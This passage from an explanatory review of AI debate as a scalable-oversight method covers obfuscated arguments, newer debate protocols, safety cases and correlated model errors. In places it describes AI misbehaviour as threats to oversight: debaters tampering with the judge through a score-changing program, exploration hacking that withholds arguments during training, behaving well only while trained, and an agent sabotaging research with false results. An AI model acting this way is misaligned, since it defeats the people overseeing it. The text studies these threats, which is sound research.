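This makes the complexity theory in the last section less promising. The prime-counting debate worked because Bob could count the primes in each half and so always knew which half contained Alice's mistake. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess at every split. Barnes and Christiano argue that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. In this class, one adviser writes out a proof of manageable length, and the judge checks it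 using some random choices. PSPACE, the class in the original theorem, is believed to be much larger.

A debater can be sure of a conclusion but unable to defend it. Barnes and Christiano think this is common among human experts. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, partly because one approach to the problem feels clean and another feels messy. The physicist's concepts also make the reasoning short. Someone without those concepts needs a much longer argument, and the physicist's instincts may not help much in finding a mistake in it. The weather-forecasting system in the last section is in a similar position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that a computation can be short in a form that an AI system can judge but too long for the system to ever write out in a form that a person can judge.

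Readers of the original post suggested several solutions. One was to let the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons would again rest on experience that a layperson can't check. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano said this works and is close to how they would run debates in practice. However, this approach limits debate to questions whose arguments are short enough to write down.

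Supporters of debate can also change the rules so that a liar gains nothing from building such an argument, as the prover-estimator protocol tries to do. Irving says the new protocol has its own requirements, including that the first debater knows how to answer the claims correctly.

Nobody knows how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice. The evidence from the human debates is thin because it comes from physics problems, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Irving accepts that the problem is real and says that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too weak to detect it. The hidden-passage debates, for instance, were too short to allow much room for a 100-step argument, so their good results are almost no evidence about this danger.

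### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving discussed scalable oversight in public with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records that the two first named beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people, which he expects neither current human institutions nor any much like them to be able to solve. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

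This disagreement is about AI risk in general, and either side could be right whether or not the correct answer wins debates. Even if it won every time, institutions might skip the debates to save money or ignore the verdicts. If debate failed, some other method might still work. Pessimism about very capable AI counts against debate only if it gives a reason to expect that one of the conditions debate needs in order to work won't hold.

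A debater defending a false answer could win by tampering with the judge. A system that can answer questions no person can answer is probably also good at planning, and training rewards it for getting the judge to pick its side, whether through good evidence or tampering. For example, the judge might run a program that one debater has offered as evidence, and the program could change the score. Kovařík and Carey allow for such cases in an extension of their model, where a "dangerous" check by the judge can bypass the debate and set the rewards directly. A less capable debater might be unable to do this, but it might also be unable to answer the questions people would want to use debate for.

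A supporter of debate can reply that the zero-sum reward gives an equally able opponent a strong reason to look for the trick and warn the judge. That could work well against slow manipulation over several turns, but it doesn't help if the trick works as soon as the judge reads the message or runs the program. The people running the debate could let the opponent inspect everything before it reaches the judge, but then much depends on whether the opponent can recognise the trick in time. An opponent that can't find one false step among 100 may not find a harmful line in a long program either.

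Yudkowsky's claim about institutions does not affect any of the four conditions for a successful debate. Feature debates can weaken the persuasive advantage of the correct answer, because with too few turns the false answer can be easier to argue for. Longer debates would help. Obfuscated arguments affect the justification, since the honest debater has the right answer but can't give the judge a reason to believe it. Extra turns help here only if there are enough to check almost every step. Tampering affects the judge, and a longer debate gives the debaters more chances to try it.

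## The view that the rules must protect the honest side

Since 2023, Irving and several computer scientists, including Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, have worked on stricter rules for debate. They don't expect the correct answer to win unless the rules keep the honest debater's work manageable and stop a dishonest debater from gaining an advantage from obfuscated arguments.

### Writing out every step

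Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start with documents such as contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but experts can't read every draft a model writes in training. They treat such a task as a computation of *T* steps, some of which are mechanical while others need a person's judgement, such as whether a clause is clear. The debaters predict what a person would say, while the judge can ask real people. Human answers are expensive, so the judge should need only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is.

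In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the computation himself. An obfuscated argument fails here because Bob can check every step. Each honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* operations, or roughly 20 million for a million steps, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called doubly-efficient because both the honest debaters and the judge have a manageable amount to do.

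Complexity theorists also know how to check a long computation with a single untrusted prover and no opponent. Their classic methods need a formula for every step, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. The debate protocols treat a person as a black box, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single provers are false for computations that can consult a black box. Adding a competing debater solves the problem, because Bob only has to point to a step and the judge can then ask the black box about that one step.

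*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult human judgement or an outside database. It does so because, it argues, debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of which tells the truth, and this may be unrealistic. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equal ability, since the honest side can beat a far more powerful liar. But the honest side must still be able to carry out the whole computation, and the theorem shows only that honesty would win, not that either debater will be honest.

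### When people disagree

Real people give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher supplies a plan, which includes leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice carries out the plan, and each step goes as follows:

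1. Alice reports how likely a person is to say yes. For one study, she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number. If the result is at most 0.75, they record "yes" and leave the study out. Neither can rig the draw as long as the other picks at random.
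3. Bob either lets the debate go on to the next step or stops it.
4. If Bob stops it, the judge puts this one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded step gives the verdict. In another version, Alice also writes the plan and must justify it, and Bob can dispute her justification in the same way.

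Suppose the plan, carried out honestly, gives "yes" at least two thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and at most one third of the time when it is no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice then wins at least 60% of the time when the right answer is yes, whatever Bob does, and that an honest Bob wins at least 60% of the time when it is no. So *w*, the share of disagreements that the correct side wins, is at least 0.6 for a single debate. With a majority vote over 101 independent debates, the correct side wins about 98% of the time.

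The proof needs one more condition, because Alice could misstate every probability by too little for the judge to notice. Suppose a plan asks 100 questions and gives "yes" only if every answer is yes. If people say yes to each question 98% of the time, the plan gives "yes" 13% of the time. Alice can make "yes" look certain by reporting 100% at every step. Bob can dispute any of these reports, but the judge then has to tell 98% from 100%.

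The condition, called Lipschitz continuity, limits how much such small errors can add up. Let *O*(*z*) be the chance that a person says yes to question *z*, and let *P_O*(*x*) be the chance that the plan then gives "yes" on input *x*. The plan is *K*-Lipschitz if, for any other set of human responses *O′*,

|*P_O*(*x*) − *P_O′*(*x*)| < *K* · max |*O*(*z*) − *O′*(*z*)|,

where the maximum is over all questions *z*. In words, if no single judgement shifts by more than one percentage point, the plan's result shifts by less than *K* points. In the 100-question example, *K* has to be above 43, because errors of two points move the result by 87. If the plan instead picked one of the 100 questions at random and followed the answer, *K* would be about 1.

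The number of people the judge must ask grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. The protocol's formula, 192(150*K*)² ln 100, gives about 20 million answers for one disputed step when *K* is 1, and about 39 billion when *K* is 44. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presumably chose the constants to simplify the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer answers. But when *K* is large, it would take less work to have people check every step.

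These figures look very different from the 23 bits the judge reads in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where checking one logical operation settles a computation of a million steps. That judge makes no errors and never has to average over people who disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read much less. If an answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits. The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power. The paper doesn't settle how much a judge would have to read if their computing power were limited, or if some steps depended on human values.

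Doubly-efficient debate also works only when Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. A model that knows an answer from a learned pattern, like the weather forecaster earlier, may have no such argument. Even when one exists, writing it out may take too long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that makes a large change to a program. The model would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

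### Making the claimant find the critic's mistake

Prover-estimator debate goes back to following a single branch of the argument, but it changes who has to find the error. The 2018 rules require Bob to say which part of Alice's argument is wrong, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. Under the new rules, Bob only has to give sensible probabilities, and Alice has to show where they are wrong.

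1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. He can say, for example, that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other.
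5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Alice's reward in a round is

stake × *s* × (*v* − *p*).

Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability, and *v* is 1 if the drawn subclaims imply "yes" and 0 if they imply "no". The sign *s* is +1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes grow each round, so an early lie can't earn Bob more than he loses when Alice catches it later.

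An invented example shows why obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest debater. The argument is split once, into ten subclaims, and the stakes are 1/4 for the opening answer, 1/2 for the middle round and 1 for the last. Alice falsely answers "yes" with an argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true. One of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives "yes" a probability of 0 and Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false, which makes each 90% likely to be true. This is consistent with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing in the middle round either.

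In the last round, Alice has to pick a subclaim and bet against Bob's 90%. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that it is too high also averages 0. She could do better only if she knew where the flaw was, and an honest "no" at the start would have earned her 0.25.

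The rules also have to protect Alice when she is right and Bob is lying. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and her conclusion needs only six of them. Bob can deny the conclusion consistently by saying that exactly five are false, which gives each a 50% chance of being true by his account. Alice then picks any subclaim, the human judge finds it true, and she gains 0.5. Now suppose her conclusion needs all ten. Bob only has to say that one is false, so his account gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice gains only 0.1.

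| What happens | Opening reward | Middle round | Last round | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True "yes", Bob honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True "yes", needs six of ten subclaims, Bob lies | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True "yes", needs all ten subclaims, Bob lies | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| False "yes" with a hidden flaw, Bob honest | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |

Bob does better by telling the truth when six subclaims are enough, but he does better by lying when Alice needs all ten. In that second case, her true argument gets less than the 0.25 it should.

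### Stability and its price

To rule out the case where Bob's lie pays, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adds a stability condition. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims and *z′* a random set of answers in which each one differs from the truth with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

P(*z′* leads to a different conclusion from *z*) ≤ *ρε*.

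The condition allows the errors to be correlated, as they are when Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false. In the example, *ρ* is 2 when six subclaims are enough and 10 when Alice needs all of them. The stakes in the table are for *ρ* = 2. The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the claim that most studies support it would mean overturning a quarter of the supportive ones, so *ρ* is 4.

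If an argument isn't stable, an honest Bob can still defeat a lying Alice. But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments, so the protocol loses its ability to recognise Alice's true answers. This is an obvious problem for mathematical proofs, since one wrong line can ruin a proof. The paper suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts and using the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

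Setting the stakes for a larger *ρ* would fix the problem with the argument that needs ten true subclaims, but it would also shrink Alice's reward. With *ρ* at 10, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns only 0.01. In general, she can count on 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the argument splits. A larger *ρ* also makes training slower. Under the 2018 rules, if an argument splits six times into ten parts, a Bob who guesses where a hidden flaw lies finds it about once in a million debates. Under the new rules, the debaters need on the order of *ρ*^*d* training debates to learn anything useful. For the same argument, that is 64 debates when *ρ* is 2, but again a million when *ρ* is 10.

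Alice also has to know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. To guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, with *ρ* at 2 and six splits, the theorem about training allows each of the two conditions to fail on only about eight questions in 100,000. The theorem also assumes that Bob always gives a nearly perfect response to Alice's current strategy, so the paper suggests training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained. If training fails because the arguments are unstable or Alice doesn't know the answers, her average reward falls below a known threshold, which gives developers a warning.

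The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound in the theorem contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not whether ordinary training would find one.

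The theory is also young, and the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors of the July 2026 version. It is not known whether another protocol could do without stability. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for more work of this kind, including proofs that some forms of oversight are impossible.

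### When the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

The theorems so far show which strategies win, but a model at the start of training hasn't learned those strategies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that must use the judge's verdicts to learn what the judge accepts. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question and argues for its answer, and a Responder argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict but never the right answer. The aim is for the Proposer to give as few wrong answers as possible.

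Earlier theory scores each debater by its loss, the number of rounds in which the verdict goes against it. This works badly for the Responder, which loses every round whatever it does if the Proposer is always right and argues well. Its worst possible loss is therefore the same for every strategy, so even a Responder that agrees with everything counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues propose that the Responder minimise its regret instead, which leaves out the rounds it could not have won with any reply. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

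Their example has one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. If the Proposer uses the sound argument, the judge picks the right answer whatever the Responder says. If it uses the unsound one, the judge picks whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and tries another combination only after it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer then never loses and keeps repeating the mistake, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 wrong answers on average. If the Responder always names the opposite answer, the Proposer loses whenever it uses the unsound argument and tries another combination, which lowers the average to at most 1.5.

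Zero-sum training probably wouldn't produce the Responder that always agrees. A model rewarded after each round would earn nothing by agreeing in this example and should soon learn to object. But the result shows that a theoretical guarantee based only on worst-case loss can't rule out a useless critic.

Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which opposing debaters that minimise regret can still be wrong in half of the rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate. In their model, though, the cooperating debaters both aim to give as few wrong answers as possible, and a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward that directly. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward for the same reason.

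Wrong verdicts also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that for some debates, learning takes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge but can take a number proportional to *k* × *d* when the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong.

### What else has to hold

Even when honesty is the best strategy, a trained model may not play it. Buhl and colleagues examine what else developers would have to show. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They treat honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument depends on four claims: that the debaters have learned to play well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that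 the agent stays about as honest in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could avoid making a strong counterargument to keep training from reinforcing it. The debaters would then seem to have settled on their best strategies when better ones existed. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards this way, and they say nobody yet knows how to get it. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she and Bob probably weren't holding back.

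For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. Debate has to reach the same answers by following only one branch, so it needs stability and protection against obfuscated arguments. The answers also have to be true. A false claim could survive even the full process if Alice used a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere, because no judge would see both. Questioning separate copies of Alice could expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step. Human judges can also share a bias, which won't average out over training as random errors should.

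Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the debaters' messages convey to the judge.

The third claim is in doubt because the model may face different questions in use than in training, and because it might behave well only while it is being trained. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the agent while it works, with a debate about every answer and action. When the agent finishes a research paper, a separately trained version of the model would debate the paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every debate.

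The last claim restricts where developers could use the method. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after a fixed period such as 12 hours. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in that time and 1% of them are wrong. Nobody knows which ten will be wrong, so Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile system has chosen them to do as much harm as possible. The setting is safe enough only if ten such actions can't cause a disaster, so a low error rate isn't enough where a single action could cause one.

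Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety from this sketch. In their diagram of the argument, they leave the box for evidence of stability blank.

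## What a disagreement between the two answers shows

A debate can reach the right answer only if one of the debaters has it. In most experiments, researchers guarantee this by assigning each debater an answer, and they tell both to stick to their sides. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, forbid a debater to concede. The disagreement in an assigned debate shows only that the researchers gave the debaters different answers to defend.

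When a question has a single right answer and the debaters reach their own answers, a disagreement is evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake, but not that the other is right. The debaters may also share a mistake, in which case they agree and there is no debate. The questions they disagree on are probably harder than average, so a judge's success rate on assigned debates may not apply to them.

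### When neither debater is right

On a yes-or-no question, two debaters who are both wrong must agree, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. With more possible answers, they can both be wrong and still disagree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong models agree, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they guessed randomly among the three wrong options.

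In the equal pair from the first section, both debaters are right on 55% of questions, exactly one is right on 30% and neither is right on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a mistake and skip the debate on 9% of all questions. On another 6% they defend two different wrong answers. They therefore disagree on 36% of questions, and in one sixth of those disagreements the judge has no right answer to pick.

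Sometimes models disagree because the question itself is flawed. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports how twelve models did on 3,076 medical questions. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of them, and all twelve missed 107. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for both groups and judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 60 of the 445 and 65 of the 107. If it was right, about one in seven of the questions the leading models disagreed on had no reliable correct answer. But if it shares the other models' mistakes, it would tend to mark correct keys as wrong.

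### Mistakes the debaters share

A shared mistake does more harm than a disagreement between two wrong answers, because the user has no warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

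*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 4% + 0.3 × 16% = 8.8%. In that case, the second model rejects the other 11.2% that the first accepts, so even a perfect judge of their debates could correct only a little over half of the first model's mistakes.

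Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. To catch some of these errors without knowing the answers, they also asked each model separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the check misses the error because each model's answers are consistent.

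Pairing models from different companies should help, and Chen and colleagues found larger potential gains from such pairs, but Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit. When they read each model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second way of reading the activity, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. As the formula shows, the models' error rates also matter, and a partner from another family may be less accurate.

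The problem may get worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend on a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes could still fall, but a growing proportion of the remaining mistakes would never reach a judge.

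### Why the disputed questions are harder

If two capable models disagree, the question is probably difficult. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had three models from different companies label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority vote was. This is partly because at most one of three different labels can be right, but the same limit applies to debaters who give different answers.

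The selection can make a judge look much better in testing than in use. Suppose an experimenter holds debates with assigned sides on 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. The judge picks the correct side on 85% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. When the same two debaters choose their own answers, they disagree on 40 of the easy questions and 100 of the hard ones, and one of them is right each time.

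| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Judge picks the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned debates on every question | 800 | 200 | 680 + 120 = 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Debates only where the debaters disagree | 40 | 100 | 34 + 60 = 94 of 140 (67%) |

The judge is no worse at easy or hard questions in the second set, but hard questions make up 71% of that set and only 20% of the first. For the unequal pair in the first section, debate had to pick the correct side in more than 75% of disagreements to beat trusting the better model. An experimenter who measured 80% on the first set would recommend debate, but a user who got 67% on the second would have done better without it. Even 67% may be too high, because the 40 easy questions that two strong models dispute are unlikely to be typical easy questions.

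Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate between models that had reached different answers by themselves. They asked two pairs of models very hard multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept the 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models. They were right on 19.6% of these questions on their own and 49.2% after a debate.

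A judge who tossed a coin between the two debaters' answers would have scored 50%, so most of that improvement could come from learning which two options to choose between rather than from the arguments. On questions from the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the judges scored between 33% and 44% after a debate, which is worse than a coin toss. The more accurate model in each pair was right in about 65% of these disagreements, so a user who knew which model that was would have done better by choosing its answer than by relying on the debate.

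Judges did much better in the hidden-passage experiments, where they were right 76% to 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues studied natural disagreements, but they also used harder questions and hid no text from the judge, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from selecting for disagreement. Their filter also removed every case in which both models were wrong, which real users can't do.

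### Letting the stronger model choose its side

In consultancy, the experimenter normally assigns the answer the adviser argues for, but researchers can also study answers the adviser chooses itself. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes letting the adviser choose even if it might be trying to deceive its users. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible, and users would accept whichever answer it chose.

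The argument assumes, as debate does, that the best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one. If so, an adviser trying to win will pick the right answer, whatever its other aims. An adviser that chooses its answer may also reason better than one assigned a side. Suppose the only way to settle a mathematical statement is a long calculation with an unpredictable result. An adviser with a free choice can do the calculation first and then defend the result, while an adviser or debater with an assigned side has little reason to show the calculation, since the result will support the other side half the time.

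If the wrong answer is easier to argue for, the same adviser will pick it every time. If the two answers are equally convincing, a dishonest adviser can also be wrong every time, but if the adviser's side were assigned at random, the judge would have a 50% chance of being right. Someone replying to Roger's post doubts that the right answer has any advantage when the judge hears only one side. A layperson might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, one that it is irrational. In a debate, the layperson would hear both and have to choose. Another reply raises the concern that judges will stop paying attention once the adviser is usually right.

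Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate in 2024. In their open debate, one debater defends the answer it would choose and the opponent automatically gets the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses a similar arrangement. For their comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned debates and consultancies, picking out the side that matched the answer the model gave when simply asked the question. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type.

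In open consultancy, the judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they followed the model's choice less often. They were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

But overall accuracy didn't improve. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the model chooses correctly on 84% of questions.

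| | Judge follows a right choice | Judge follows a wrong choice | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 95% | 80.6% |
| Open debate | 85% | 55% | 78.6% |

The opponent helps the judge reject 45% of the wrong choices instead of 5%, but there are few wrong choices, and the judge loses more by doubting the many right ones. For a user who wants an answer now, consultancy is slightly better than debate in this example, and trusting the model without a judge is better than either.

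The debate is more useful for training. If the judge's verdict is the reward, the adviser in the example gets the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the reward doesn't train it to answer correctly. In the debate, a right answer wins 30 percentage points more often than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that open debate is less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes.

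They also found that judges did worse when an adviser chose the wrong answer than when the experimenter assigned it. They suggest this happens because a model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, while a coin toss assigns answers regardless of difficulty. This is the same selection effect as in the last example, and it affects the judge even without a second debater.

The experiment doesn't test Roger's main claim, because nobody had trained the models to persuade the judge. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Roger wrote that the most interesting experiment would be to train models this way and see whether the adviser learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. The open debates also force a disagreement. If the first model chooses the correct answer, its opponent must defend a wrong one that it might never have given. As a next step, Kenton and colleagues suggest letting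 both debaters choose their answers freely.

### Asking the models to settle it themselves

Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing the debate with an attempt to agree. Their method, disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation and looks for the crux of a dispute, meaning the premise, step or sub-question on which the two arguments differ. If two models calculate different doses of a drug, for example, the crux might be whether the patient's weight is in pounds or kilograms, which someone could check without being able to calculate the dose.

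1. The models answer separately, and each gives its reasons.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

In the comparison debates, the models had to keep their first answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the 620 disputed questions, averaged over benchmarks and judges. In the "separate advice" column, the judge read five turns of argument from each model, but neither model saw the other's arguments.

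| Pair of models | Better model alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average and did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. The gain was 21.3 points for the second pair and 4.3 for the first. Only the second pair did better than its more accurate member alone. With the first pair, the judge would have done better reading the two models' separate advice.

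The judge seldom had to check the one small point that the method is supposed to give it. Both pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. So the accuracy depends almost entirely on which model changes its answer. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded decisions, from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%.

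Nearly every dispute ended in agreement, but the final answer was wrong 38% of the time, so the two models must have agreed on the wrong answer in more than a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. In each of these cases, one model started with the right answer and gave it up. In a debate, the judge would at least still have had that answer to consider.

The information in a disagreement matters more when the judge can use it. For the first pair of models, Jiang and colleagues compared judges of three levels of ability. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The researchers think the stronger judges could learn something from the conflict between the arguments. The differences are small and come from a single pair of models, but they make sense. A judge who can't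 tell which side is right will pick the correct answer about 50% of the time whatever the debaters do, so almost any sensible way for the models to agree will do better.

The method also relies on models that follow instructions and try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues argue that a dishonest model would be just as much of a problem for debate. But in a zero-sum debate, each side gains by exposing the other's false statements, while in this method neither model gains by doing so.

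In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) study the effects of discussion without a judge. Three copies of the same model answer a question, read each other's responses and may change their answers over three rounds. In the control, each copy reconsiders its answer the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. The researchers ran this experiment with three fairly small open-weight models.

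After discussion, all three copies gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than after separate reflection, depending on the model. Discussion made the majority's answer only about one percentage point more accurate than a vote taken beforehand, and for one of the three models that gain was uncertain. When the copies began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. After twelve rounds of discussion, the three copies together were worth barely more than one independent voter.

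This setting differs from AI debate, where two debaters defend fixed answers and a judge decides. Because those debaters can't switch sides, neither can talk the other into a shared mistake during the debate. Three copies of one model can also form a majority, unlike two debaters, and are especially likely to make the same mistakes. This setting is more like disagreement resolution, where models may change their answers and the judge almost always accepts the answer they agree on.

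When copies of one of the models discussed their answers, about 65% of their changes of mind were predictable once a copy had read the others' responses and before it had written any reasoning of its own. Two debaters that read each other's work before answering may therefore agree without either having checked the other's work. For their agreement or disagreement to be informative, an experimenter has to collect both initial answers before either debater sees the other's.

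## Whether debaters argue better for the correct answer

A debater can win a debate for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as being more skilled than its opponent or having an easier answer to defend. To isolate the persuasive advantage of the correct answer, experimenters have the same debater argue each answer in turn, with the same opponent and judge, and compare how often it wins with each.

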